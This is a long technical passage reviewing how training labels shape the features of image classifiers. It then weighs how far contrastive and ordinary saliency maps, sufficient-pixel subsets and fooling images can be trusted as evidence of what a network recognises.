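More training images could change the learned features even if the labels stayed the same. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest total description of the training data, which includes the rule that predicts the labels and the corrections for the rule's mistakes. A complex rule takes longer to describe, so it shortens the total only when there are enough images for its greater accuracy to remove more corrections than the extra length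 it adds. The theory therefore predicts that networks move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the data grows, and experiments on partly artificial data followed this pattern.

A controlled comparison would train both networks on the same images and change only the labels. In Dietterich and Guyer's experiment, a second network would train on all 45,000 images, but with the 80 auxiliary classes merged under a single label. If the network with 90 labels still did better, its advantage would have to come from the distinctions between the auxiliary classes.

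Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, ran a control of this kind on DomainNet, where each image is labelled with both an object and a style, such as photograph, painting or clip art. They trained one ResNet-50 to classify images by object, with 300 classes, and another to classify the same images by style, with five. They then tested both on 50 unseen objects in the same five styles.

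With the softmax score, the network trained on objects reached an AUROC of 0.751, while the one trained on styles reached 0.514. All 15 detection methods that Long and colleagues tried scored between 0.49 and 0.53 with the style labels. The images were the same, so the number of images cannot explain the difference.

One network was trained on 300 classes and the other on 5, but the opposite test helps to rule out this difference as the explanation. When the unseen images were quick line drawings of familiar objects, the network trained on five styles reached 0.948 and the one trained on 300 objects reached 0.804. With clip art as the unseen style, the scores were 0.845 and 0.530. So training on a few classes can work better than training on many if the labels require the relevant distinction. A few of the other methods gave the network trained on objects the higher score on some styles,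 but none made the style labels useful for finding unseen objects.

Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to name the shape, the texture or the colour of objects in artificial images from a single pool, with seven classes for each task. To compare two networks, they measured which pairs of images each one represented as similar and then correlated the results. Two networks that were trained to name shape but started from different random weights had a correlation of 0.62. Networks trained on different tasks resembled each other less than they resembled an untrained network. Changing what the labels distinguished therefore changed the representation substantially, even when the kind of image and the number of classes stayed the same.

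Long and colleagues also offer a theory of which differences a network will detect. They assume that each class forms a round Gaussian cluster, that the clusters have equal spread, and that the classifier is linear. If μ₁ to μ_k are the centres of the k known classes, the semantic difference space is the set of all directions that can be built from the differences between centres:

S = span(μ₁ − μ₂, ..., μ_{k−1} − μ_k)

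They prove that training removes the classifier's weights on every direction at right angles to S. An unseen class that differs from a known class only in those directions therefore produces the same outputs, however large the difference. This extends the earlier two-class Gaussian example, in which the shared measurement x₂ had no effect on the label.

With k classes, S has at most k − 1 dimensions. In E1 it has one, which runs from "red and rectangular" to "blue and circular". The red circles in E2 add a second dimension, so a classifier can weigh colour and shape separately.

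The theorem describes linear classifiers, and Long and colleagues extend it to non-linear ones only under strong assumptions, such as independent inputs. They call this a conceptual extension rather than a full account of deep networks. The E1 network's success with blue rectangles is compatible with the theorem, because a blue rectangle falls halfway along the single available direction.

### Coarse and fine labels

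The same images can also carry more or less detailed labels. A photograph of a cat might be labelled "animal" or "cat", and only the more detailed label requires the network to tell it from a dog. Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, show what this adds to the loss. For an image of a cat, the cross-entropy loss with fine labels splits into two parts:

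−log p(cat) = −log p(animal) − log p(cat | animal)

Suppose a network shown a cat gives "cat" a probability of 0.5, "dog" 0.4 and two kinds of vehicle 0.05 each. Its probability for "animal" is then 0.9. The first part of the loss, for recognising an animal, is 0.11, and the second, for telling the cat from a dog, is 0.59. When a network is trained on coarse labels, the loss includes only the first part, so the network gains almost nothing from learning how cats differ from dogs.

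*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) proves, for a two-layer network trained with cross-entropy, that whether the labels are coarse or fine determines which features the network learns. In the paper's model, every image in a broad class contains a common feature, and each of the class's k subclasses also has a feature of its own. With coarse labels, the common feature appears in k times as many training images as any one subclass feature, so the parts of the network that detect it grow about k times faster. The subclass features then remain almost undetected, as in gradient starvation. With fine labels, both kinds of feature are equally frequent within each subclass, and the parts that detect them grow at similar rates.

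They also trained a vision transformer, a standard type of large image network, on the 12.7 million images of ImageNet-21k with labels at several levels of detail. They then froze its features and fitted a linear classifier to the 1,000 classes of the usual ImageNet:

| Classes in training | Accuracy on the 1,000 classes |
|---|---|
| 38 | 57.35% |
| 519 | 68.95% |
| 2,281 | 75.66% |
| 21,843 | 81.45% |

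The images were the same in every row, so the labels alone account for a difference of 24 percentage points. However, the finest labels cover many of the 1,000 test classes, so the comparison measures how much detail the features keep rather than how well they work on unseen classes. Hong and colleagues also trained only one network at each level.

Training on more labels doesn't help if the labels don't match visible differences. Hong and colleagues trained networks on photographs of plants and animals using various sets of fine labels, then retrained them to sort the images into 11 broad groups. Training on the 11 groups from the start gave an error of 5.25%. Training first on 1,103 biological categories lowered the error to 4.79%, but with still finer categories it rose slightly. Training first on randomly assigned labels gave errors above 6%, regardless of the number of labels.

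Pirovano and colleagues found that the benefit also depends on how the fine classes are grouped. In small networks trained on CIFAR-10, fine labels never improved accuracy at telling animals from vehicles, since detecting wheels or paws is enough. Fine labels consistently helped when the task was to tell cats and trucks from dogs and cars, because this grouping already requires the network to separate cats from dogs. These results concern accuracy on known classes. Learning to tell cats from dogs may not help a network recognise animals, but it may still help it detect that a fox is neither.

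Finer labels improve accuracy less as the number of coarse classes grows. *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) found that the gain on CIFAR-100 was negligible once there were more than 15 coarse classes. It proposes that this is because a network trained on more coarse classes already learns most of the features it needs to classify the test images.

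Fine labels can even help a network to detect the absence of something that all its classes share. Long and colleagues trained a network only on 100 breeds of dog. With the softmax score, the AUROC for images from 20 classes of other objects was at least 0.95, although being a dog does not separate any of the breeds from another. This is probably because the features that do separate breeds, such as the shape of the muzzle or the set of the ears, are mostly parts of a dog. An image without a dog lacks these features too, so the network can reject it without having learned what dogs have in common.

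## Attribution that compares a class with its rivals

Changing the training labels shows which features a network learns, but not which of them determine the label it gives a particular photograph. Researchers use attribution maps to study individual decisions. The most common maps show how each part of an image affects the logit of one class, but not how it affects the logits of competing classes.

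### What an ordinary map measures

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced the basic gradient map for deep image networks. If a logit were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would show how much that pixel mattered. A deep network's logit is far more complicated, but for images close to a given image x₀ a weighted sum is a reasonable approximation:

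z_t(x) ≈ w · x + b, where w = ∂z_t/∂x at x₀

Here z_t is the logit of class t. The map shows the size of w at each pixel, which is how quickly the logit would change if that pixel changed slightly.

Gradient maps of single pixels tend to be speckled and hard to read. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) proposed in the paper of that name, works on a late layer of the network instead. Such a layer consists of many channels. Each channel is a coarse grid laid over the picture (14 by 14 cells in VGG-16) that records how strongly some pattern appears in each cell. Grad-CAM has three steps:

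- It computes the gradient of the class's logit with respect to every cell of a channel and averages these gradients, which gives the channel one weight.
- It multiplies each channel by its weight and adds the results into a single grid.
- It sets negative values to zero, because those cells probably belong to other classes in the picture.

On a photograph of a cat beside a dog, the Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog. Grad-CAM can therefore find the evidence for a class when the rival class is elsewhere in the picture. It is less useful when both classes are plausible labels for the same object. *SCOUT* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2020) gives the example of a map for "truck", which might cover the wheels, hood, lights and flatbed, although a car has all of these except the flatbed. The paper adds that when an object fills the picture, the heat map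 often covers the whole object.

In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) measured how much the maps for two competing classes overlap. For each image, they made a map for each of the network's top two classes and compared the highest-ranked 5% of pixels in each map. They then tested whether the typical overlap was below half. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet photographs, they could not show this for three of four standard networks. They could for the fourth, DenseNet-201, but not when they took the maps from a different late layer. So an ordinary map often looks much the same for the top class as for the second-ranked class.

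### Subtracting the rivals

A classifier picks the class with the highest logit, so an explanation of its choice has to include the other logits. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) showed that using the gradient of the softmax probability instead of the gradient of the logit is enough to include them.

Let p_t be the probability of class t, and let s stand for any rival class. Differentiating the softmax gives:

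∂p_t/∂z_t = p_t(1 − p_t)

∂p_t/∂z_s = −p_t p_s

Raising the class's own logit increases its probability, and raising a rival's logit decreases it, more so if the rival is already probable. A pixel x affects p_t through all the logits, so the chain rule gives:

∂p_t/∂x = p_t(1 − p_t) ∂z_t/∂x − Σ_{s≠t} p_t p_s ∂z_s/∂x

Taking out the common factor p_t(1 − p_t) leaves:

∂p_t/∂x = p_t(1 − p_t) × [∂z_t/∂x − Σ_{s≠t} α_s ∂z_s/∂x]

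α_s = p_s / (1 − p_t) = e^(z_s) / Σ_{k≠t} e^(z_k)

The expression in square brackets is the contrastive map, which equals the ordinary gradient for class t minus a weighted average of the gradients for its rivals. The weights α_s are a softmax over the rivals alone, so they sum to one and the most probable rival gets the largest weight. The factor in front of the brackets is the same for every pixel, so it does not change which pixels stand out. The map is also the gradient of the log-odds of class t against all the other classes combined.

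Suppose a network gives a photograph of a seabird a probability of 0.6 for albatross, 0.36 for fulmar and 0.04 for sparrow. The rivals' weights are then 0.36/0.4 = 0.9 for the fulmar and 0.04/0.4 = 0.1 for the sparrow. Take one pixel on the wing and one on the beak, with these gradients:

| Pixel | Albatross logit | Fulmar logit | Sparrow logit | Ordinary map | Contrastive map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
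| Wing | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 − 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 0 = 0.3 |
| Beak | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0.9 × (−1) − 0.1 × 0 = 1.9 |

The ordinary map ranks the wing first because the wing raises the albatross logit most. But the wing raises the fulmar logit just as much, so it only helps to rule out the sparrow, which was never likely. The beak raises the albatross logit and lowers the fulmar logit, so the contrastive map ranks it first.

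Wang and Wang compare this weighting with two simpler ones. Mean contrast gives all rivals the same weight, so the wing and the beak would both score 1.5. With 200 classes, each rival would have a weight of 1/199, and the map would be almost the same as an ordinary one. Max contrast subtracts only the strongest rival, which gives 0 for the wing and 2 for the beak. This is close to the weighted result when there are two strong candidates, but it leaves out a third.

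If a pixel raises every logit by the same amount, its value in the contrastive map is zero, as Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*. The contrastive map is therefore unaffected by changes to the common level of the logits, which can alter an ordinary map arbitrarily. Lerma and Lucas also describe a drawback of using probabilities, which is that when p_t is close to 1, the factor p_t(1 − p_t) is close to zero and the whole gradient almost vanishes. They therefore suggest that methods such as Grad-CAM may do better with logits. Computing the bracket directly would avoid this problem, since it leaves out that factor.

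Whether to use logits or probabilities depends on the purpose of the picture. Simonyan and colleagues also generated artificial images that maximise the score of a class. They used the logit as the score because they wanted to see only that class, and an image can reach a high probability for one class by lowering the scores of the others. A map meant to explain why one class beat another should include the influence of the other classes, so probabilities suit it better.

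The same formula works for Grad-CAM if we omit the last step, which removes negative values. The contrastive Grad-CAM map is the ordinary map for the class minus the weighted maps for its rivals, and its negative regions favour the rivals. *Score-CAM* (2019) reports a similar effect for a gradient-free method that measures how parts of the picture change the class score. On a photograph of a dog and a cat, the method's map for "cat" covered both animals when it used logits, but separated them when it used probabilities.

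### Testing the maps on close decisions

If a contrastive map finds the regions that separate two classes, keeping only the regions that favour the second most probable class should make the network switch to it. Wang and Wang illustrate this with an image of a seabird, to which their network gave a probability of 0.731 for northern fulmar and 0.221 for black-footed albatross. They blurred the regions of the image where the albatross map had negative values. The probability of albatross fell to 0.013 when they used the ordinary Grad-CAM map, but rose to 0.835 when they used the contrastive map.

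They repeated the test on five collections of similar-looking classes, using only images where the second choice had a probability above 0.1. The score was the relative probability of the second choice, meaning its share of the probability that the top two classes had between them. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the bird experiment with their own code. Both groups used VGG-16 and CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. The table shows the average relative probability of the second choice when only the positive regions of its Grad-CAM map stayed sharp:

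| Images | Unaltered image | Ordinary map | Contrastive map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, Eriksson and colleagues | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Birds, Wang and Wang | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 |
| Aircraft, Wang and Wang | 0.307 | 0.617 | 0.826 |
| Food, Wang and Wang | 0.286 | 0.669 | 0.888 |
| Flowers, Wang and Wang | 0.285 | 0.539 | 0.805 |
| Cars, Wang and Wang | 0.279 | 0.552 | 0.830 |

Part of the rise with ordinary maps may come from the blurring itself, which can weaken the winner's lead whichever pixels are blurred. When Eriksson and colleagues kept only the negative regions of the ordinary map, which should have hurt the second choice, its relative probability still rose from 0.288 to 0.402. With the contrastive map, it fell to 0.199. The contrastive results are harder to attribute to general damage, because they move in the predicted direction in both cases and end well above or below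 one half. Eriksson and colleagues blurred the same number of pixels for both kinds of map, so the contrastive map's larger effect did not come from removing more of the picture. Replacing the pixels with black or an average colour instead of blurring them gave almost the same results.

However, the test favours the contrastive map by design. Eriksson and colleagues note that a map made from the gradient of a probability can be expected to do well when the score is also a probability. The results are still somewhat informative, because the test blurs much of the picture, while a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes.

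A second experiment changed every pixel of ImageNet photographs very slightly in the direction given by each map. Across nine networks, following the ordinary gradient mainly raised the logit of the correct class, while following the contrastive gradient raised its probability and the network's accuracy. Eriksson and colleagues confirmed this pattern only after they corrected an equation in the original paper and learned from Wang and Wang that the changes had been limited to 0.003, not the published 0.001.

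Wang and Wang reported that ordinary heat maps have much larger positive than negative regions, but when Eriksson and colleagues tried to reproduce this, they found the opposite in all the images they displayed. They suspect that the two groups drew the maps differently, but the original paper does not describe its method in enough detail to check.

Contrastive maps also have an advantage only when the second class is close to the first. On images where the second class had a probability below 0.1, the top class had an average relative probability of 0.985. Keeping only the regions marked as positive for the top class changed this to 0.981 with the ordinary map and 0.979 with the contrastive one. The evidence that small regions decide between classes therefore comes from images where the network's top two classes were already close.

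Eriksson and colleagues also tried the method on a vision transformer trained to recognise dishes. Grad-CAM mostly produced maps with no visible relation to the picture, whether or not they were contrastive. A transformer mixes information from distant patches of an image, so a position in a late layer need not correspond to the same position in the picture. Gradient-weighted attention rollout, which traces how information flows between patches back through the layers, worked better. On a plate with rice and noodles, it highlighted the rice for one class and the noodles for the other, and the contrastive version showed finer detail. When one dish dominated, the two versions again looked similar.

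### Earlier ways of bringing in the rivals

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, found the same weakness in another popular method, layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes a class's logit back through the network. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed into it, until every pixel has a share. For a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the maps for "zebra" and "elephant" each showed both animals. Gu and colleagues explain that the maps depend mostly on which units were active, and the same units are active whichever class one starts from.

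Their contrastive version makes a second map for "non-zebra", subtracts it from the first, and keeps only the positive values. They built "non-zebra" either by spreading the zebra's score evenly over all the other classes or by reversing the sign of the zebra's weights in the last layer. In both cases, the zebra map now showed only the zebra and the elephant map only the elephant.

They also covered the most important point of each map with a small patch and measured how far the activation for the correct class fell. In AlexNet, the drop grew from 0.162 with the ordinary method to 0.209 and 0.203 with the two contrastive methods. In VGG-16, it grew only from 0.371 to 0.384 and 0.391, while guided backpropagation, whose maps barely differ between classes, produced a larger drop of 0.448. Because the test measures only one class's activation, it cannot show whether a region separates that class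 from another, which is what the contrastive maps were meant to show.

A zebra and an elephant also stand in different places, so a method can separate them without finding the distinctive part of a single animal. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their maps for similar classes still look alike. Wang and Wang's formula suggests a reason, at least for the version that spreads the score evenly, which gives the closest rival among 1,000 classes no more influence than any other.

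Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, let the user choose the rival. Their maps answer questions of the form "Why P, rather than Q?", where P is the predicted class and Q is any other class. They compute the loss as if Q were the correct label, and use its gradient in place of the logit gradient in Grad-CAM. With cross-entropy, this gradient is:

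∂(−log p_Q)/∂x = Σ_s p_s ∂z_s/∂x − ∂z_Q/∂x

In the seabird example, the most important pixel changes with the rival class, even though the network, photograph and prediction stay the same. The values for "albatross rather than fulmar" are 1.24 for the beak and −0.12 for the wing, while those for "albatross rather than sparrow" are 0.24 for the beak and 2.88 for the wing.

Their maps show this too. An ordinary map for a spoonbill covers its body, but the map for "spoonbill rather than flamingo" highlights the neck, which is long and S-shaped in a flamingo. For a bull mastiff, the contrast with a boxer highlights the snout, while most of the other 998 contrasts, such as those with a golf ball or a minibus, highlight the whole face. These examples are illustrations rather than measurements, but they fit the idea that a close rival makes the important region smaller.

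### What a comparison can reveal

Swapping parts between pictures tests more directly whether small regions decide between close classes. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019) took a network's internal grid of cells for a picture of one bird and replaced cells with ones from a picture of another species until the prediction changed. This took 5.3 replacements on average when the other species had similar attributes, and 7.4 when it was chosen at random. The most important cells also depended on the other species, with only 42% agreement between different choices of that species.

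*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) swapped whole body parts, using a vision transformer that scores each part or pair of parts separately and adds up the scores. Replacing parts with those of the second-choice species changed the prediction to that species for 97% of 60 correctly classified birds, after 1.4 parts on average. Removing one part without replacing it changed the prediction in only 2% of cases, so the remaining parts were usually enough to identify the bird, and the network had learned more than one separating feature. The network's design probably makes its predictions easier to change by swapping parts. In a version where all parts could influence one another, a swapped part changed the prediction to the new species a third as often.

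Together with the blurring experiments, these results are good evidence that decisions between similar classes often depend on a few small regions that distinguish them. They are much weaker evidence that the network lacks a fuller description of each class, because a contrastive map removes whatever supports both classes equally. It would leave out shared features even if the network represented them perfectly.

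Suppose a generative classifier has the exact densities of both classes in the earlier Gaussian example. At the abnormal input (2, −3), the log density of A has a gradient of −1 for x₁ and 6 for x₂, so it is very sensitive to the shared feature x₂. But the log-odds are 2x₁, so the contrastive map is 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. A discriminative classifier that ignored x₂ would have the same map, so the recognition and discrimination accounts predict identical contrastive maps here.

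*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the texture of the fur may explain why a dog is a husky and not a shih-tzu, but not why it is a dog and not a cat. A saliency map that highlights only fur might therefore reflect the comparison someone chose, rather than the limits of what the network has learned about dogs.

Changing only the last layer can also change an attribution map. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) froze a network trained without labels and fitted two last layers to the same features, one with cross-entropy and the other with a loss that judges each class separately as present or absent. They showed the network grids of pictures from different classes and used layer-wise relevance propagation to explain each class. With cross-entropy, 52% of the positive attribution fell on the correct picture, compared with 92% for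 the other loss. A poorly focused map is therefore not evidence that the features lack information about a class.

To find out whether a network represents what its classes share, researchers would have to change a shared feature and measure each class's logit, not just the difference between them. Removing the wings from an image of a seabird might not change whether the network classifies it as an albatross or a fulmar. But if both logits fell sharply, the network would have detected that something was missing, even though the contrastive map gave the wings almost no weight.

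## How far saliency maps can be trusted as evidence

An ordinary saliency map cannot reliably show whether a network recognises a class or only tells it apart from others, even though, unlike a contrastive map, it involves no explicit comparison with rival classes. The map can change when the predictions do not, and a gradient can be large where the picture contains no evidence. It is therefore unsafe to infer recognition from a map for "albatross" that covers the whole bird, or discrimination from one confined to the beak.

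### Different maps from the same predictions

Softmax ignores any amount added equally to all the logits, and Srinivas and Fleuret point out what this means for maps made from logit gradients. If g(x) is any function of the image, adding it to every logit changes the gradient for class t to:

∂(z_t + g)/∂x = ∂z_t/∂x + ∂g/∂x

The last term can take any value at any pixel. In the earlier seabird example, the wing pixel had gradients of 3 for albatross, 3 for fulmar and 0 for sparrow. If g has a gradient of −3 at that pixel, the three gradients become 0, 0 and −3. The wing pixel no longer shows up in the ordinary albatross map, although its contrastive value is still 0.3.

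In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) built a network with this flaw from VGG19, a standard image network trained on ImageNet. They summed the activations in the top-left cell of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. Grad-CAM maps made from the logits then highlighted the upper left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Maps made from the probabilities did not change. Further training would not remove the added term, because the loss has no gradient with respect to it.

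Networks trained in the usual way probably have less of this freedom. If weight decay has shrunk the sum of each feature's last-layer weights across classes to zero, the average logit is the same for every image. Its gradient is therefore zero, so subtracting the average from a logit doesn't change that logit's gradient. The ordinary saliency map is then already a comparison with the average class, so it doesn't show what the network has learned about one class in isolation.

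Saliency maps made from the loss or the probabilities are safer, but they can still mislead. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding ε sin(mx) to the loss changes it by at most ε but can change its gradient by as much as mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while the gradient can change by as much as 10.

Some methods' maps also depend on how the pixels are encoded. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, compared two networks for handwritten digits, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. They adjusted the second network's first layer so that all later computations were the same in both networks. Raw gradients were identical, but layer-wise relevance propagation and multiplying each gradient by its pixel value both gave different maps for the two networks. When they shifted the inputs by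 a fixed pattern of checkered boxes, the boxes appeared in the maps of several methods.

### The density model hidden in the logits

If the loss leaves logit gradients so free, it is puzzling that maps from ordinary networks often follow the object. Srinivas and Fleuret's explanation builds on their reading of each logit as an unnormalised log density. If all classes are equally common, this gives:

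∇ₓ z_t(x) = ∇ₓ log p(x | y = t)

On this reading, a logit map shows which pixel changes would make the image more or less typical of class t, according to a density model implicit in the classifier. A proposed explanation for why the maps look sensible is that this model partly matches the true distribution of images.

They tested this by improving the match in some networks and worsening it in another. Their main tool was score matching, which trains a model's log density to have the same gradient as that of the data. The data's density is unknown, but the objective is equivalent to minimising an average over the training images:

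J = E[ trace(∇ₓ² log p(x)) + ½ ‖∇ₓ log p(x)‖² ] + constant

The first term measures curvature and is most negative when the density falls off steeply around an image. The second term is smallest when the gradient at the image is zero. Minimising both terms puts the training images near peaks of the density.

Srinivas and Fleuret trained four versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100: an ordinary one, one with score matching, one with a reward for the opposite curvature ("anti-score-matching"), and one with only a penalty on large logit gradients. To judge each version's density model, they changed random images step by step to raise the logit of a class, then measured how often a separately trained classifier assigned the resulting images to that class.

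| Training | Accuracy on real images | Generated images assigned to the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The better a network's density model, the clearer its saliency maps. The clearer maps were also better for finding pixels that could be replaced without reducing accuracy. This was true even when the ordinary network was tested, so a different network's gradients were a better guide to its behaviour than its own.

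These results support the proposed link, but smoothness could explain much of the pattern, because the gradient penalty produced the most recognisable images without explicitly modelling the density. Srinivas and Fleuret also leave open why ordinary training would produce a reasonable density model, though they suggest that gradient descent may itself favour small gradients.

The ordinary network's 59% rate is ambiguous evidence for the recognition account. It is far above the 1% expected from guessing among 100 classes, but another classifier can name an image's class if the image has only the features that separate that class from the others. Srinivas and Fleuret found less favourable evidence when they added random noise to real images. On average, the ordinary network gave the noisy versions a higher density than the originals, while a network with a good description of its classes should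 give them a lower one.

### Large gradients where there is no evidence

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether the pixels with the largest gradients are the ones that carry information about the class. Their measure, DiffROAR, works as follows:

- Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient.
- Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom k%. Set all other pixels to zero.
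- Train a new network on each copy, and subtract the test accuracy for the bottom pixels from that for the top pixels.

A random ranking would score zero on average. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever k was below 40%, which means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest. Simpler networks had positive scores on photographs of house numbers but scores close to zero on pictures of clothing.

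Adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered slightly to raise the loss as much as possible, scored well above zero on all four datasets. Allowing larger alterations during training raised the score further.

Retraining avoids testing a network on a kind of image it has never encountered, but *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape of a mask can reveal the class by itself. The bottom-ranked pixels might therefore help a new network through their positions, whatever their colours. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that processing the map without using any information about the network, such as by blurring it, can change the results of these tests. The negative scores are therefore a reason for caution about gradient maps, but they do not prove that large gradients mark the wrong pixels.

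Shah and colleagues' second experiment avoids this problem because they knew which part of each image showed the class. They made a dataset called BlockMNIST by stacking two blocks, one with a handwritten 0 or 1 and the other with a fixed pattern of lines that gave no information about the class. The digit was equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. Their networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the block with the pattern changed almost none of the predictions. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

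A saliency map for one image may also mark places that hold the evidence in other images, an effect called feature leakage. In one experiment, the digit was always in the top block, so no image had evidence elsewhere. The gradients of ordinary networks then highlighted only the top block, which is consistent with this explanation.

Each input in their simplified dataset is a list of ten numbers, all zero except one of the first five, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The sum of the first five numbers is enough to classify every input correctly. The gradient of this sum is 1 for each of the five numbers, although only one of them contains evidence in any given input. Shah and colleagues prove a similar result for extremely wide networks with one hidden layer. At least one of the classifiers that separate the two classes by the largest margin has a loss gradient that is equally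 large at every position where evidence can occur and zero elsewhere.

A map that covers a whole cat could therefore come from a network that uses only the ears, if the ears appear in different places in different photographs. Contrastive gradient maps can have the same problem, because the loss gradient for the correct class is the contrastive map multiplied by −(1 − p_t). In the example with ten numbers, multiplying each gradient by its input would pick out the right position, but Kindermans and colleagues found that the results of this method depend on how the pixels are encoded.

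### Keeping only a few pixels

Instead of interpreting a gradient, researchers can remove most of a picture and check whether the network still recognises it. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for sufficient input subsets. A set of pixels S is sufficient for class c if the network's probability for c stays above a threshold τ when the other pixels take a neutral value:

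p(c | x_S) ≥ τ

The subset is minimal if no pixel can be dropped from it. To search for one, they repeatedly removed the pixel whose loss reduced the network's confidence least. On CIFAR-10, the average subset that kept the confidence at 99% contained under 5% of the pixels. Carter and colleagues then kept exactly 5% of the pixels in every image, and also trained new networks on these reduced images. They repeated both tests with randomly chosen pixels:

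| Test accuracy | ResNet-20 | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, full images | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Original network, selected 5% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Original network, random 5% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| New network trained on selected 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| New network trained on random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

Four people correctly classified an average of 19.2% of images reduced to a selected 5% of their pixels. The networks were slightly more confident on these pixels than on the full images. An adversarially trained network also accepted such subsets, although gradient maps look much better for networks of that kind.

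On ImageNet, Carter and colleagues used a faster, gradient-based search on the Inception v3 network and found that about 9% of an image's pixels were enough for 90% confidence. These pixels were often outside the object, such as the edge of the plate and the table for "pizza", bamboo for "giant panda", and sky for "traffic light".

Carter and colleagues selected pixels that preserved the original network's prediction, so the pixels' positions alone may reveal that prediction. They take the success of the newly trained networks as proof that the selected pixels hold real statistical patterns, but those networks may have learned to use the positions instead. A network that did so would match the original network's accuracy, and the new networks came close. The accuracies of 50 to 54% with random pixels are better evidence that a few scattered pixels carry real information, because random positions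 reveal nothing about the class.

The selected pixels also depended heavily on the network. Those chosen for one ResNet-18 gave it an accuracy of 94.8%, but another ResNet-18 trained from different random weights got only 25.8% on the same reduced images. There are more than 10⁸⁰ ways to choose 5% of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. A search through that many combinations can find one that happens to work, even if the network uses much more of the picture when classifying the full image.

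### Are masked images a fair test?

A picture with 95% of its pixels missing is unlike anything in training, so the network's response may reveal little about how it classifies complete photographs. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples in which masking part of an image caused a ResNet-50 to choose a plausible but wrong class. Vision transformers, which can leave out the masked patches entirely, still classified these images correctly. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) found that a linear correction to the logits reduces this kind of bias, which suggests that part of the effect comes from the last step of the computation.

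A network may also classify a reduced image using different internal channels from those it uses for the complete image. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) tested this by disabling the channels that supported the network's prediction for the complete image, then measuring how well the network still classified partly revealed images. For a map optimised without constraints, the network kept 79% of its original score, a much smaller loss than with the usual attribution methods. Disabling the same number of random channels left about 99.5%. Carter and colleagues' search also optimises the network's response to partial images, so it may find pixels that the network classifies through channels it uses less for complete photographs.

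The objection is weaker when the question is whether a network would reject an unseen class. Unseen classes are also unlike the training data, and a network with a description of a cat should lose confidence when nearly all of the cat is missing. The reduced images show that a network can stay confident anyway, but not how often it would do so for real objects, because the pixels in these images were selected to keep its confidence high.

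### Confident labels for pictures of nothing

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, created images from scratch with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of images and keeps the one to which the classifier gives the highest probability for each class. One version changed pixels separately, while the other used a small program to generate each pixel's colour from its position, which produced regular patterns.

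Both versions, one using separate pixels and the other regular patterns, quickly produced unrecognisable images that LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, was harder to fool with separate pixels. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence was 21.6%, although images for 45 classes reached at least 99%. With regular patterns, the median reached 88.1% after 5,000 rounds.

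The images that fooled the networks in Nguyen and colleagues' study often contained a feature of the target class without the object. The image for "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many images repeated the same feature, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the networks tend to learn local features rather than the overall structure of objects. They attribute the high confidence to discriminative training and suggest that generative models may be harder to fool.

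Such images are similar to the fur rug in the earlier example. Different networks also responded to some of the same features in them. Nguyen and colleagues took images evolved for one ImageNet network and tested them on another with the same design but different initial weights. The second network gave 64% of the images the same label, but both networks gave that label at least 99% confidence in only 6% of cases.

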